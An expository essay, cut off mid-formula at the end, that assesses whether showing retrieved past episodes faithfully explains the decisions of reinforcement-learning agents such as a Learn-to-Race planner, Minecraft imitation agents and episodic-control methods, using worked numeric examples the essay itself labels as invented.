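# Whether nearest-neighbour retrieval from an agent's past episodes explains its decisions

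## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many agents store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from those weights. Other agents record individual past moments and decide by looking them up.

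In *Planning with RL and episodic-memory behavioral priors*, Beohar and Melnik (2022) built a planner that drives a simulated car in Learn-to-Race, a Formula 1-style racing simulator. The planner compares the view ahead with stored moments from earlier driving, picks out a handful that look similar, and ranks them by how well things went afterwards. It then copies the action from the highest-ranked moment, so if the car steered left then, the planner steers left now. Beohar and Melnik object that the usual alternative, training a neural network to score every action, produces policies that people cannot interpret and therefore struggle to validate. They say their own planner's decisions are interpretable. A person can look at the stored moments, with the action and score attached to each, and see where the steering command came from.

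The claim is that showing those moments explains the car's choice. It is appealing because the car did copy its action from the moment shown. But much happens before the copying, and we need some terms to describe it.

### One decision, step by step

The state is the situation the agent faces at a given instant, which for the car is roughly the stretch of road in front of it. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here a steering command and an acceleration command, each a number between −1 and 1. After every action the simulator returns a reward, a number that grows with the share of the track the car has just covered and becomes sharply negative if at least two wheels leave the road. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. This car's policy is to look up similar past moments and copy the action from the best one.

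A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one episode, such as a run that ends when the car slides off the track. Beohar and Melnik call each stored step a trajectory point. Each point links to the step that followed, so the program can look up what happened afterwards. The agent's episodic memory is the collection of all its trajectories, which it can consult as individual experiences, unlike knowledge spread through network weights.

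Comparing camera pictures directly would work badly, because two views of the same bend can differ in almost every pixel. Instead, a learned function called an encoder turns each observation into a short vector, and observations count as similar when their vectors are close. The racing car's encoder first marks which pixels belong to the road, then compresses that outline into two numbers. Anything the outline leaves out, such as a grandstand, cannot affect which memories count as similar. In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the program fetches the stored points whose vectors are closest to that of the present state.

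That leaves the ranking. The value of a state is an estimate of the discounted future reward that follows from it, and one can equally speak of the value of an action taken in that state. The return, which the value estimates, is

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

with the sum running to the end of the episode. The discount rate γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, and it fixes how much later rewards count.

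Suppose the car finds two stored approaches to a similar bend. In one it kept its speed, earned 1 twice, and then ran off the road for −10. In the other it braked and earned 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With the discount rate γ at 0.9, the fast approach is worth 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2 and the slow one 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76, so the car brakes. With γ at 0.2, the values become 0.8 and 0.64, so the car keeps its speed. The pictures of the two approaches are the same in both cases, so a person who sees them also needs the discount rate to understand why the car chose as it did.

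### A memory built for fast learning

The idea of acting on single memories came into reinforcement learning from neuroscience, and it was not meant as a method of explanation. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why an animal should rely on its memory of one event instead of statistics gathered from many. Researchers already distinguished planning with a model of the world, which they associated with the prefrontal cortex, from habit, which they associated with part of the striatum. Lengyel and Dayan proposed a third way of controlling behaviour, called episodic control, and tied it to the hippocampus.

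Their argument is about early learning. Planning requires a search through many possible futures, which strains working memory and introduces errors. After little experience, the available actions look almost equally good, so even a small error can make the wrong one look best. Habits can't help yet because they take a long time to form. Under those conditions, it is better to repeat whatever worked. The simulated episodic controller stores the sequence of states and actions that led to an unexpectedly large reward and follows it again when it reaches any state in the sequence. If several sequences fit, it follows the one that led to the largest reward.

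In simulations on branching decision trees, the episodic controller's crude rule beat an error-prone planner when experience was scarce, and the advantage lasted longer when the trees had more branches. Its duration also depended on how much error Lengyel and Dayan assigned to the planner, a choice they admit was arbitrary. With more experience the controller barely improved, and its final performance was poor, but they expected the other systems to have taken over by then.

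Nine years later a group at Google DeepMind turned the proposal into a working agent for video games. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, started from a complaint about data: deep reinforcement learning typically needed tens of millions of interactions, or hundreds of hours of play, to match a person at an Atari game. Their agent keeps a table that holds, for each state and action, the highest return it has ever obtained from that combination. In a state it has never met, it estimates each action's value by averaging over the *k* most similar stored states in which it took that action,

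$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q\big(s^{(i)},a\big),$$

and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

The agent initially learned faster than the neural-network agents it was compared with in all five Atari games, though some of them later overtook it in two games. Part of its early advantage came from repetition, since 10% to 60% of the situations it met in these games exactly matched a stored one. In a three-dimensional maze, fewer than 0.1% did, and nearly every decision relied on the nearest neighbours among the stored situations.

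Two features of this design affect how well it can explain the agent's decisions. First, the table never lowers an entry, so one lucky outcome remains the recorded value of that action. Blundell and colleagues note that this makes the method unsuitable where outcomes are random. Second, a single choice can depend on many memories. In the maze, the agent averaged over 50 neighbours for each of eight actions, so up to 400 stored entries contributed to one move. The racing planner copies a single stored action, which is much easier to show to a person.

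Faster learning remained the goal as designs grew more elaborate. When Le, George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, added learned summaries of whole trajectories, they still justified episodic memory by its sample efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. Interpretability is a second use for episodic memory. The original purpose does not count against this use, but nobody designed the memory for people to read.

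### Explaining by precedent

The idea that a retrieved episode explains a decision comes from a separate, older field called case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate it with a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They trace the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, and to CYRUS, a program from the early 1980s that answered questions about the travels of the US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Related work grew out of law, where a system called HYPO used precedents to argue both sides of a dispute. Because people also reason from examples, researchers in this tradition came to regard the retrieved case as a ready-made explanation. This view is popular, but of the sixteen projects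 that Gates and Leake surveyed in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (2021), only five had tested their explanations on people. *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems* (2021) also points out that these systems are regarded as transparent, yet explain why a case matched with little more than a similarity score.

### Retrieval that decides and retrieval that comes afterwards

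In built-in retrieval, the agent's decision comes from the retrieved cases, and it could not decide without them. Case-based reasoning proper and the racing car both work this way. In post-hoc retrieval, the agent decides by some other means, usually a neural network, and a separate search then finds past cases that resemble the present one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and makes a similar distinction between "intrinsic" methods, whose policy people can interpret by design, and post-hoc methods, which are applied after learning has finished.

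Retrieved cases can look identical on a screen whether or not the system used them to decide. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a network that predicts house prices accurately but offers no reasons. It can be paired with a case-based "twin" that searches the same data and reports that similar houses sold for similar sums, although the network did not look up those houses when it made its prediction. To tie the twin to the network, the designer estimates how heavily the network weighs size, location and other features, and makes the search use the same weights. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

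Researchers disagree about how far such pairing can justify the use of post-hoc cases. Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, holds that people seem to dislike explanations by similar case and that other methods supply better grounds for a conclusion. He conjectures that such explanations should be avoided unless the system itself uses nearest neighbours or something close to it. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replies that it depends on what the person wants to trust. A similar case with a known outcome is useful evidence about whether a particular answer is good, however the system reached it, provided that similar problems in the domain have similar solutions. But if the person wants to know whether to trust the system, the search has to use the factors that drove the system's own decision. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest,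 because both authors allow explanation by similar case for the racing car.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The standard objection to assuming that built-in retrieval automatically explains an agent's decisions comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people often confuse: faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who would be better off with no explanation than with one that reads well but has little to do with how the program made the prediction.

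Jacovi and Goldberg make two further points that apply to the racing car. They argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. They note that researchers once considered attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language network draws on each word, inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this. They also reject human approval as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched a model's inner workings would not have needed the explanation.

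We can instead use a test that the explanation might fail, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts first among its requirements. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on retrieved examples in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. They ranked training examples by similarity to a new input, once for a trained classifier and once for a copy with random weights. If the two rankings agree, the examples give no information about the trained model. Similarity between raw inputs was bound to fail because its calculation doesn't use the model. Similarity measured in the network's last hidden layer passed, but this shows only that it meets a minimum requirement.

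Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and it is probably fairest to judge built-in retrieval that way. The copied moment accurately shows where the action came from, but it leaves out the encoder, which determined what counted as similar, and the discounting, which determined what counted as promising. How serious those omissions are depends on what the viewer wants to find out.

### Four questions a person may be asking

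Saulières reports a scheme by Milani and colleagues that sorts explanations of agents into those about features of the state, those about past experience or the make-up of the task, and those about long-term behaviour. Most people who ask "why?" also need to know why the agent took one action rather than another, which makes four separate questions.

1. What will the agent do next? Someone who has studied the retrieved moments for one bend should be able to say what the car will do at another. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of this kind, in which people see only the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's output.

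2. Why this action rather than another? The alternative in such a question is the foil. For the car it might be braking where it chose to accelerate. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) notes that lawyers cite precedents that went their way alongside similar ones that did not, and argues that an explanation should ideally address the contrast instead of merely presenting similar cases.

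3. Which features mattered? Aamodt and Plaza add in passing that the physician's reminder should rest on the symptoms and not, say, on the patient's hair colour. The remembered patient has both, so naming that patient does not settle which of them prompted the memory. A stored bend likewise has a curvature, a width and a position in the frame.

4. Which experience taught the agent to do this? The copied moment is one candidate. Others are the roughly 600 early pictures on which Beohar and Melnik first trained the encoder, none of which need appear among the neighbours, though they helped to determine which neighbours the car found.

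## The racing planner: how it retrieves, ranks and acts

How well a copied moment answers such questions depends on how the car collected its memories, which of them it considers at a given instant, and how it picks one. Beohar and Melnik set these steps out in five short algorithms, and a reader can follow most of the path from camera picture to steering command. They describe the planner as loosely based on Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. The racing planner looks ahead by reading what happened next in old recordings instead of trying out actions.

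### From camera picture to stored memory

The car's encoder consists of two neural networks. A U-Net turns the camera picture into a black-and-white mask of the road, and a variational autoencoder compresses the mask into the two-number code. The autoencoder learns by rebuilding images from their compressed versions, and masks with similar shapes tend to get similar numbers.

The planner divides this map into a 100 by 100 grid and places each trajectory point in the cell that matches its coordinates. Each cell records the average discounted return of its points. Each point also stores its episode, its step number and a shortcut to a later point in the same recording.

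The simulator supplies the car's speed, but Beohar and Melnik compute the coordinates from the road mask alone, so a slow and a fast approach to the same bend can have the same coordinates.

### How the car filled its memory

Training has three phases. In the first, the car drives straight at constant speed for 20 episodes. Because the track curves, every episode ends with the car leaving the road. The program then labels the last frames of each episode unsafe and the earlier ones safe.

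In the second phase, which lasts another 20 episodes, the car still drives straight while the view looks safe, but takes a random action when it looks unsafe. Some of these actions keep the car on the road and others don't, and the memory stores both kinds. This driving rule is the "behavioral prior" in the paper's title, and it takes the place of the expert demonstrations used in many other systems.

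In the third phase, the planner itself drives. If it finds a promising memory nearby, it copies that memory's action. If the best nearby memory has a low value, it takes the action it has tried least in that part of the map. If it finds no memories, it acts at random. After each episode, the program computes the returns, adds the new points to the memory and retrains the autoencoder.

The memories are limited as explanations in two ways. First, retraining the autoencoder moves the coordinates, and Beohar and Melnik's heatmaps from before and after training show the stored points spread differently over the grid. Two moments that were neighbours in one episode may not be neighbours in the next, so a set of retrieved cases explains a decision only for the version of the encoder running at the time. Second, the first left turns in the store came from random swerves. If one of them is retrieved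 with a high value, that is evidence that things went well after the turn on that occasion, but the turn itself was not chosen for a reason.

### Choosing an action

At every step, the planner finds the grid cell for its current view and searches that cell and the eight around it. These nine cells make up less than a thousandth of the grid. Beohar and Melnik restrict the search so that the planner doesn't copy a very successful moment from an unrelated stretch of road.

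It then measures how far each point in those cells lies from the present situation. Write $s_0$ for the coordinates now, and $s_{-1}$ and $s_{-2}$ for the coordinates one and two steps earlier. The distance between the present situation *s* and a stored situation *s′* is

$$\Delta(s,s') = \lVert s_0-s'_0\rVert^2 + \lVert s_{-1}-s'_{-1}\rVert^2 + \lVert s_{-2}-s'_{-2}\rVert^2 ,$$

where each term is the squared straight-line distance between two places on the map. Beohar and Melnik include the earlier states because a single view often doesn't determine what will happen next. A car drifting towards the edge of the road and a car recovering from the edge may see the same thing for an instant, but their previous views differ. The history probably also carries a trace of the missing speed, since the view changes more between steps when the car is going fast.

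The planner keeps the ten points with the smallest distances. For each one, it follows the recording forward for up to ten steps and notes the highest value along the way. It then copies the action stored at the point whose recording reached the highest value. After one step, it starts a new search.

Because the search restarts at each step, the winning value shows how well things once went after this action, but doesn't forecast what the car will do now. Suppose the value peaked seven steps after the stored moment. The car in the recording reached that peak through a series of actions, but the planner copies only the first and may take its next action from a different recording.

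### One decision with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented, and they leave out seven of the ten neighbours to keep the example short. The car approaches a gentle bend, and the planner finds these stored moments:

| Distance from the present situation | Action taken then | Highest value in the next ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | left | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | straight | 6.3 |
| 0.08 | right | 5.0 |

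The planner goes straight. It rejects the left turn, which is the closest case, because that case has the lowest value of the three. In this example, the most similar memory does not predict the car's action.

Distance determines only which ten memories make the list, and after that a memory at 0.08 counts as much as one at 0.02. If someone deleted the "straight" memory, the car would steer right, which is the action of the least similar memory in the table. If the left turn had a value of 6.4 instead of 4.1, the car would turn left. If ten other memories lay closer than 0.08, the right turn would drop off the list, however well it had gone.

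A fair display of this decision therefore needs the full table of candidates and their values. The winning picture alone shows that the car once went straight on a similar bend. It doesn't show that the car could also have turned left or right, or that both turns had worse records.

### When nothing nearby is good enough

Sometimes every neighbour has a poor record, or there are no neighbours. During evaluation, the car no longer explores, and the planner instead extends the search to the entire grid. Beohar and Melnik say that this search is guaranteed to find a positive match, but that it takes longer and the match can be poor.

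The guarantee suggests that the wider search works differently from the normal one. If the planner still kept only the ten nearest points, it would mostly retrieve the same neighbours that had just failed, and nothing would guarantee a positive value. The printed algorithm omits the limit of ten from the second search. Taken literally, this means the planner ranks its whole memory by value and copies the action from the highest-value moment, whether or not that moment resembles the present one.

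In that case the retrieved picture would still correctly show where the action came from. But it might show a fast, straight stretch of road while the car was heading off the edge of a bend, and "this worked in a similar situation" would no longer be true. An engineer would also most want an explanation at moments like these. Beohar and Melnik don't report how often the fallback ran during their tests, so it could account for a few decisions or many.

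### How well the planner drives

Beohar and Melnik measure success as the percentage of a three-lap run that the car completes, and compare their planner with four others.

| Driver | Share of the run completed | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 100% | 114.0 |
| Racing planner | 93.3% | 59.3 |
| Model predictive controller | 69.5% | 40.5 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 11.8% | 22.1 |
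| Random actions | 1% | 9.4 |

Soft Actor-Critic is a standard reinforcement-learning method that stores its policy in a neural network. A model predictive controller uses equations for the car's motion to plan a few steps ahead, and learns nothing from reward. Beohar and Melnik report that the planner, including its encoder, took 2 hours to train, compared with 48 hours for Soft Actor-Critic. In the third phase, the planner reached a 100% success rate after 24 episodes, or about 40,000 interactions with the simulator.

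Only the planner's row comes from their own experiments. They took the other rows from *Learn-to-Race*, by Herman, Francis and colleagues (2021), who built the simulator and offered these agents as reference points without claiming that they were state of the art. The model predictive controller, for instance, followed the centre line at a deliberately cautious 45 km/h and relied on estimates of the car's physical properties. Soft Actor-Critic learned to stop about a third of the way round the first lap to avoid leaving the track. Herman and colleagues trained it for roughly a million steps, about 25 times as many as the planner needed, but *Learn-to-Race* doesn't give the 48-hour figure.

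The drivers in the table also may not have raced on the same track. Beohar and Melnik say they tested on an unseen track but don't name it. The borrowed figures come from a model of a Las Vegas circuit. In a companion paper from the same month, *Solving Learn-to-Race Autonomous Racing Challenge by Planning in Latent Space*, Beohar, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) say they had no local copy of that circuit and could report only a single leaderboard score for it. The planner's figures, however, have error margins, which normally require repeated runs.

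Even on the same track, the comparison would be weak evidence about retrieval itself. Soft Actor-Critic worked from 32 numbers that summarised the whole camera image, including the scenery, while the planner worked from a clean outline of the road. Some of the planner's advantage may come from that better input. The results do show that an agent can drive most of three laps by copying single remembered actions, so this kind of decision-making is at least practical, but they don't show whether a person can understand the decisions.

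### The evidence for interpretability

Beohar and Melnik say that two figures show the planner's decision process. The first shows one query state beside the stored states that rank 1st, 10th and 100th by distance from it. Each state appears as a camera picture, a road mask and a map position, with its action and value. The second shows the closest neighbours of a query state, in which the car had taken different actions, and gives the value of each. Beohar and Melnik conclude that their approach provides "interpreted agent decisions".

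The first figure is mainly evidence about the encoder. It shows that the nearest state resembles the query and that the resemblance fades further down the list. But the list is ordered by distance, whereas the planner chooses its action by value. The state in 100th place could not have influenced a normal decision, because the planner considers only ten neighbours.

The second figure comes much closer to showing a real decision, because it lists the alternatives with their scores and lets a reader see why one action beat another. The invented table above imitates this kind of display. But the figure illustrates only one case, and Beohar and Melnik don't say how they chose the query state, so a reader can't tell whether a typical decision would look as tidy.

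They ran no user study, so nobody outside the project had to predict the car's next move, spot a mistake or say what the pictures meant. They also didn't test faithfulness. One easy test would have been to delete the winning memory, run the same moment again and check that the car switches to the runner-up's action. The copying rule makes the planner likely to pass, but Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about methods that people call inherently interpretable applies here too, and the test could have exposed a difference between the algorithm as described and the program that drove the car.

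### What the description leaves unclear

There is some reason to suspect such a gap, because the paper doesn't fully specify how the planner ranks what it retrieves. Each cell stores the average return of its points, and each point also has its own return, but Beohar and Melnik never say outright which of the two the planner uses for ranking. The ranking function's name, `ngrid_max`, suggests the cell averages. Their formal goal, to maximise the expected reward for a stored state and action, fits the individual returns better.

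How the planner ranks points can change its decision. In another invented case, which ignores the ten-step look-ahead, one cell holds five left turns with returns of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which average 3.4. The cell next to it holds several moments of driving straight, all with a return of 5. The car turns left if the planner ranks points by their own returns, because the lucky left turn has the highest return, but goes straight if it ranks them by cell average, because 5 is higher than 3.4.

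Using cell averages also makes the explanation less complete. When each memory is scored by its own return, the picture of the winning moment and what followed it contains everything that produced the score. A cell average depends on other memories too, which the viewer doesn't see and which may record different actions. Removing one memory would shift the average for all the others in the cell, making the deletion test harder to interpret.

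The threshold for a "good enough" neighbour is also uncertain. The list of settings puts it at zero, but comments in the algorithms refer to "min(10%)", which might mean the lowest tenth of all values. The main text says that the planner explores when its best match is poor, as it does during training, but the algorithm cited for this searches the whole grid instead. The evaluation procedure also stores every new step, but the paper does not make clear whether the car can retrieve those steps later in the run.

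These gaps matter for interpretability because a person looking at ten pictures with ten numbers needs to know what the numbers are. They would matter little in a paper about lap times.

### The companion agent and its votes

The companion paper describes an agent that the same group entered in the Learn-to-Race competition. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, lists Beohar and Heinrich among the winners in *Congratulations to the Winners!* and reports more than 400 participants. The agent uses the same road mask and two-number code as the planner, but adds the car's speed to the state and chooses its actions differently.

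The planner first finds the five stored states nearest to the current one and averages their values. If the average is positive, the car drives straight. If it is negative, the planner looks up five more neighbours in a second memory, which holds only corrections that brought the car back to safety, and takes whichever action most of those five used.

Such a decision has no single precedent, so an accurate display would need to show five values for the judgement that the car was in danger and five votes for the correction. It couldn't show failed corrections, because the agent discards them, whereas the planner keeps its bad memories and can show them beside the good ones. The retrieved cases also wouldn't explain how fast the car took the bend, because the agent sets its speed from a separate record of how fast it had managed to drive each segment of the track.

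Beohar and colleagues report that this simpler agent completed every track, averaging 112 km/h on one it knew and 73 km/h on the unknown Las Vegas circuit. They mention poor interpretability as a drawback of deep networks, but they didn't test whether their own agent was easier to understand; the competition scored completion and speed.

In a side experiment, Beohar and colleagues replaced the first lookup with a neural network that estimated values directly from the camera picture. The driving results were similar, even though only the lookup version could show five past cases to justify its judgement of danger. They also warn that nearest-neighbour lookup works well only when the state has few dimensions and little noise, which limits how far a success with two-number road outlines carries over to richer settings.

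### Copying human players in Minecraft

Melnik and a new group of collaborators soon tried a richer setting, the MineRL BASALT 2022 contest. Agents had to carry out four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a village house. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing these tasks but no rewards, so there were no values by which to rank the neighbours.

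Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*, dropped the ranking and had their agent copy the closest recording. They explicitly assume that similar situations call for similar actions, that a situation can be represented as a vector, and that the distance between two vectors measures how similar the situations are. Their encoder is Video PreTraining (VPT), a large network already trained on more than 70,000 hours of video. It represents each moment as a vector of 1,024 numbers and takes up to 128 earlier frames into account.

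The agent also copies for longer. It follows a recording until its situation has drifted too far from the recorded one, or until 128 steps have passed, before searching again. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so a single retrieval can determine the agent's actions for more than six seconds. When the agent jumps, the reason may be that a person jumped at that point in a recording the agent selected several seconds earlier, when the two situations looked more alike.

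Malato and colleagues show current frames beside the retrieved ones and plot the distance between them. In the cave task, when the agent started a search because it had drifted too far, the average distance fell from 0.37 to 0.17. This confirms that the search finds closer recordings, as it is designed to, but doesn't show whether the recordings help anyone understand the agent.

Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues studied the same approach at greater length in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), which contains the nearest thing to an explanation in practice. They traced one successful episode through its six searches and marked each retrieved moment on a map of the stored frames. Four of the six moments fell among pictures of caves. The agent entered a cave after about 15 seconds, so the trace fits its behaviour and gives a rough account of what it was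 copying.

Malato and colleagues also describe a stranger episode, in which the agent faced a cave, quickly turned round, then searched again and returned to the same cave. They suggest that enemies in some of the caves may have influenced which recording the agent retrieved. That may well be right, but it is a guess, and they don't report looking up the recording the agent was following when it turned away. If retrieval makes decisions easy to explain, this episode was an ideal chance to show it.

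Malato and colleagues' maps also give a reason to be cautious about judging similarity by eye. Frames that looked alike usually lay close together, but in one group the two that looked most similar lay further apart than another pair. The researchers attribute this to the earlier frames that VPT takes into account. A person who sees only the current and retrieved frames doesn't see that history, and might reasonably wonder why the agent passed over what looked like a better match.

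*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, the organisers' report by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), describes a human evaluation of this family of agents. Judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better. Based on 3,049 valid answers, the search agent came second overall and first among the competing programs at finding caves. The judges did not see the recordings behind the agents' actions, so their verdict concerns the quality of the behaviour, not of any explanation.

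*Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) presents the next version, called ZIP. It found a cave in 43.3% of attempts, compared with 33.4% for the best of three networks fine-tuned on the same recordings, and took 32 minutes to set up. The case for ZIP is that it is quick to prepare and plays in a human-like way.

The claim about explanation came back, in a weaker form, when Malato and Hautamäki (2024), in *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies*, combined retrieval with a trained network. Their agent looks up the *k* most similar moments in an expert's recordings and counts how often the expert took each action. It then adds these counts to the network's own probabilities, after multiplying the probabilities by *k* so that both sources carry equal weight:

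$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = k\,\alpha_{\text{network}} + c .$$

Here *c* is the list of counts, and the agent draws its action at random, with average probabilities proportional to $\alpha_{\text{new}}$. In an invented example, *k* is 5 and the network gives left 60%, straight 30% and right 10%. The five retrieved moments contain one left and four straights. The totals are 3 + 1 = 4 for left, 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 for straight and 0.5 for right, so the average chance of going straight rises from 30% to 55%. We can calculate exactly how far the memories moved the odds, but the network's contribution to the decision remains opaque.

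Malato and Hautamäki tested the agent on ten simple tasks in a three-dimensional simulator. The mixture generally did better than the network alone, but overall it did worse than ZIP, which only copies. At least on those tasks, the agent whose actions are easier to trace also performed better. When they watched the mixed agent play, they could sometimes clearly see the influence of the retrieved moments. They say their method partly explains how the agent selects its actions but is far from solving the problem of explainability, and they propose explanation as a subject for future research.

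## Agents in which memory supplies only part of the decision

A retrieved case explains an action only to the extent that the case helped produce it. In the racing planner, one stored moment supplies the whole action. Other agents average fifty retrieved moments, give them less weight than a network's estimate, or feed them into a network whose output may not depend on them. A person who sees the neighbours therefore also needs to know how the agent used them.

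### Memory alone decides

The racing planner's closest relative comes from Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Episodic Control*. Their agent handles continuous actions, such as how hard to push, where no table could list every option. Each entry in its memory holds a state, the action taken and the discounted return that followed. During training, the agent finds the nearest entries, drops any that are too far away and draws one of the remaining actions at random. Entry *i*, with return $v_i$, wins with probability

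$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}} .$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours high returns. If two neighbours have returns of 2 and 1, the agent draws the better one 73% of the time when τ is 1 and over 99% of the time when τ is 0.2. The agent sometimes adds random noise afterwards, and its action then matches none of the retrieved cases.

Yang and colleagues switch off the randomness during evaluation, so the agent copies the action of its nearest neighbour. Returns no longer affect the choice, but they have already shaped the memory, because a new experience overwrites a similar old one if it had a higher return. A person shown the neighbour would see where the action came from but not the worse alternatives, because the agent deletes them.

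Memory-only control is still competitive in simulation. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested it on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, each with the short sequence of movements that followed. Their agent averages the sequences $a_i$ attached to the nearest moments, and a smaller distance $d_i$ earns a larger weight:

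$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i\, a_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}} .$$

With 13 neighbours, the agent succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 attempts without any trained policy. With one neighbour, which would be much easier to show to a person, it succeeded in 78.6%. Averaging the neighbours' movements can also produce a movement that nobody demonstrated. If one person reached round an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average goes straight into it. Grachev and colleagues guard against this by giving less weight to neighbours that disagree with the dominant group, which is another step that pictures of the neighbours would not show.

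Pritzel, Uria and colleagues average values instead of actions in *Neural Episodic Control* (2017). A network turns the screen of an Atari game into a vector *h*, and each possible action has its own memory of up to 500,000 vectors with values attached. To score an action, the agent looks up the 50 nearest vectors in that action's memory and computes

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + 0.001} .$$

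The agent then takes the action with the highest score. A neighbour at distance 0.01 gets ten times the weight of one at distance 0.1, whereas Blundell and colleagues' earlier agent weighted all neighbours equally. As before, one move can depend on hundreds of stored values, most of them for actions the agent did not take.

The values are also harder to interpret than the racing planner's returns. Each starts as up to 100 steps of recorded reward plus an estimate, drawn from the agent's own memory, of all later reward. Training then keeps adjusting both the values and the vectors. The number beside an old screenshot is therefore the agent's current estimate, and may differ a good deal from the reward that actually followed.

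### Memory and a network share the decision

One way to combine memory with another decision-maker is to let them take turns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Episodic Control*, have a language model read a description of the current state and judge whether it is critical, meaning that the choice of action could greatly change the reward still to come. If $c(s)$ is 1 for a critical state and 0 otherwise, the rule is

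$$a = \begin{cases} \text{the best action recorded at the nearest memory} & \text{if } c(s)=1,\\ \text{the action a language model proposes} & \text{if } c(s)=0. \end{cases}$$

The retrieved case explains either all of an action or none of it, depending on the step, so an observer would need to know which kind of step they were looking at. They also couldn't learn from the case why the language model called the state critical.

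Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, blend the two at every step instead. Their agent combines the nearest neighbour's action with a network's output according to the distance *d* to that neighbour:

$$\pi = e^{-\lambda d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + \big(1-e^{-\lambda d}\big)\,\pi_{\text{network}} .$$

Sridhar and colleagues set λ to 10 and scale distances between 0 and 1. An exact match gives the copied action all the weight, a distance of 0.07 gives it half, and a distance of 0.3 gives it 5%. A display could print that percentage beside the picture, but it would understate the role of memory, because the network also uses the retrieved states and their actions to produce its own output.

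Ephemeral Value Adjustments, a method that Hansen, Sprechmann and colleagues (2018), in *Fast deep reinforcement learning using online adjustments from the past*, tested on 55 Atari games, mixes values in fixed proportions:

$$Q(s,a) = \lambda\, Q_{\text{network}}(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\, Q_{\text{memory}}(s,a) .$$

To get the memory values, the agent retrieves five similar moments every 20 steps, along with the 50 steps that followed each of them. It works backwards through each recording. The action that the agent took at the time gets the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Every other action gets the network's estimate, since the recording doesn't show what it would have led to:

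$$Q_{\text{memory}}(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} r_t + \gamma V_{\text{memory}}(s_{t+1}) & \text{if } a = a_t,\\ Q_{\text{network}}(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

So even the part of the decision that comes from memory includes the network's estimates, which someone looking at the five recordings wouldn't see. When Hansen and colleagues removed those estimates, the agent did worse than a plain network.

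Memory's share of the decision is hard to determine because λ is used inconsistently. In the formula, λ is the network's weight, but in the text, λ = 0 means the network alone, which is correct only if λ is the memory's weight. Performance levelled off at around λ = 0.4, which probably means that memory had 40% of the weight.

To find out whether memory changed an action, we have to recompute the decision without memory, even if we know exactly how much weight memory had. Suppose memory has 40% of the weight, and the network's estimates are 5 for left and 4 for right. If memory's estimates are 2 for left and 4.5 for right, the mixed scores are 3.8 and 4.2, and the agent goes right because of its memory. If memory's estimates are both 4, the mixed scores are 4.6 and 4.0, and the agent goes left, as it would have without memory.

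Hansen and colleagues ran a test similar to this one on the whole agent, gradually reducing the memory's weight to zero over two million steps, and the Atari scores did not fall. Individual moves may still have changed, but by then the agent no longer needed its memory to play well. The same five recordings could therefore matter a great deal early in training but very little later.

Memory can also rule actions out. Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, stores the last steps before a simulated robot fell or crashed. During training, the network proposes several actions, typically five or ten, and the robot performs the one with the highest score

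$$S_i = D_i - \lambda\,\rho_i ,$$

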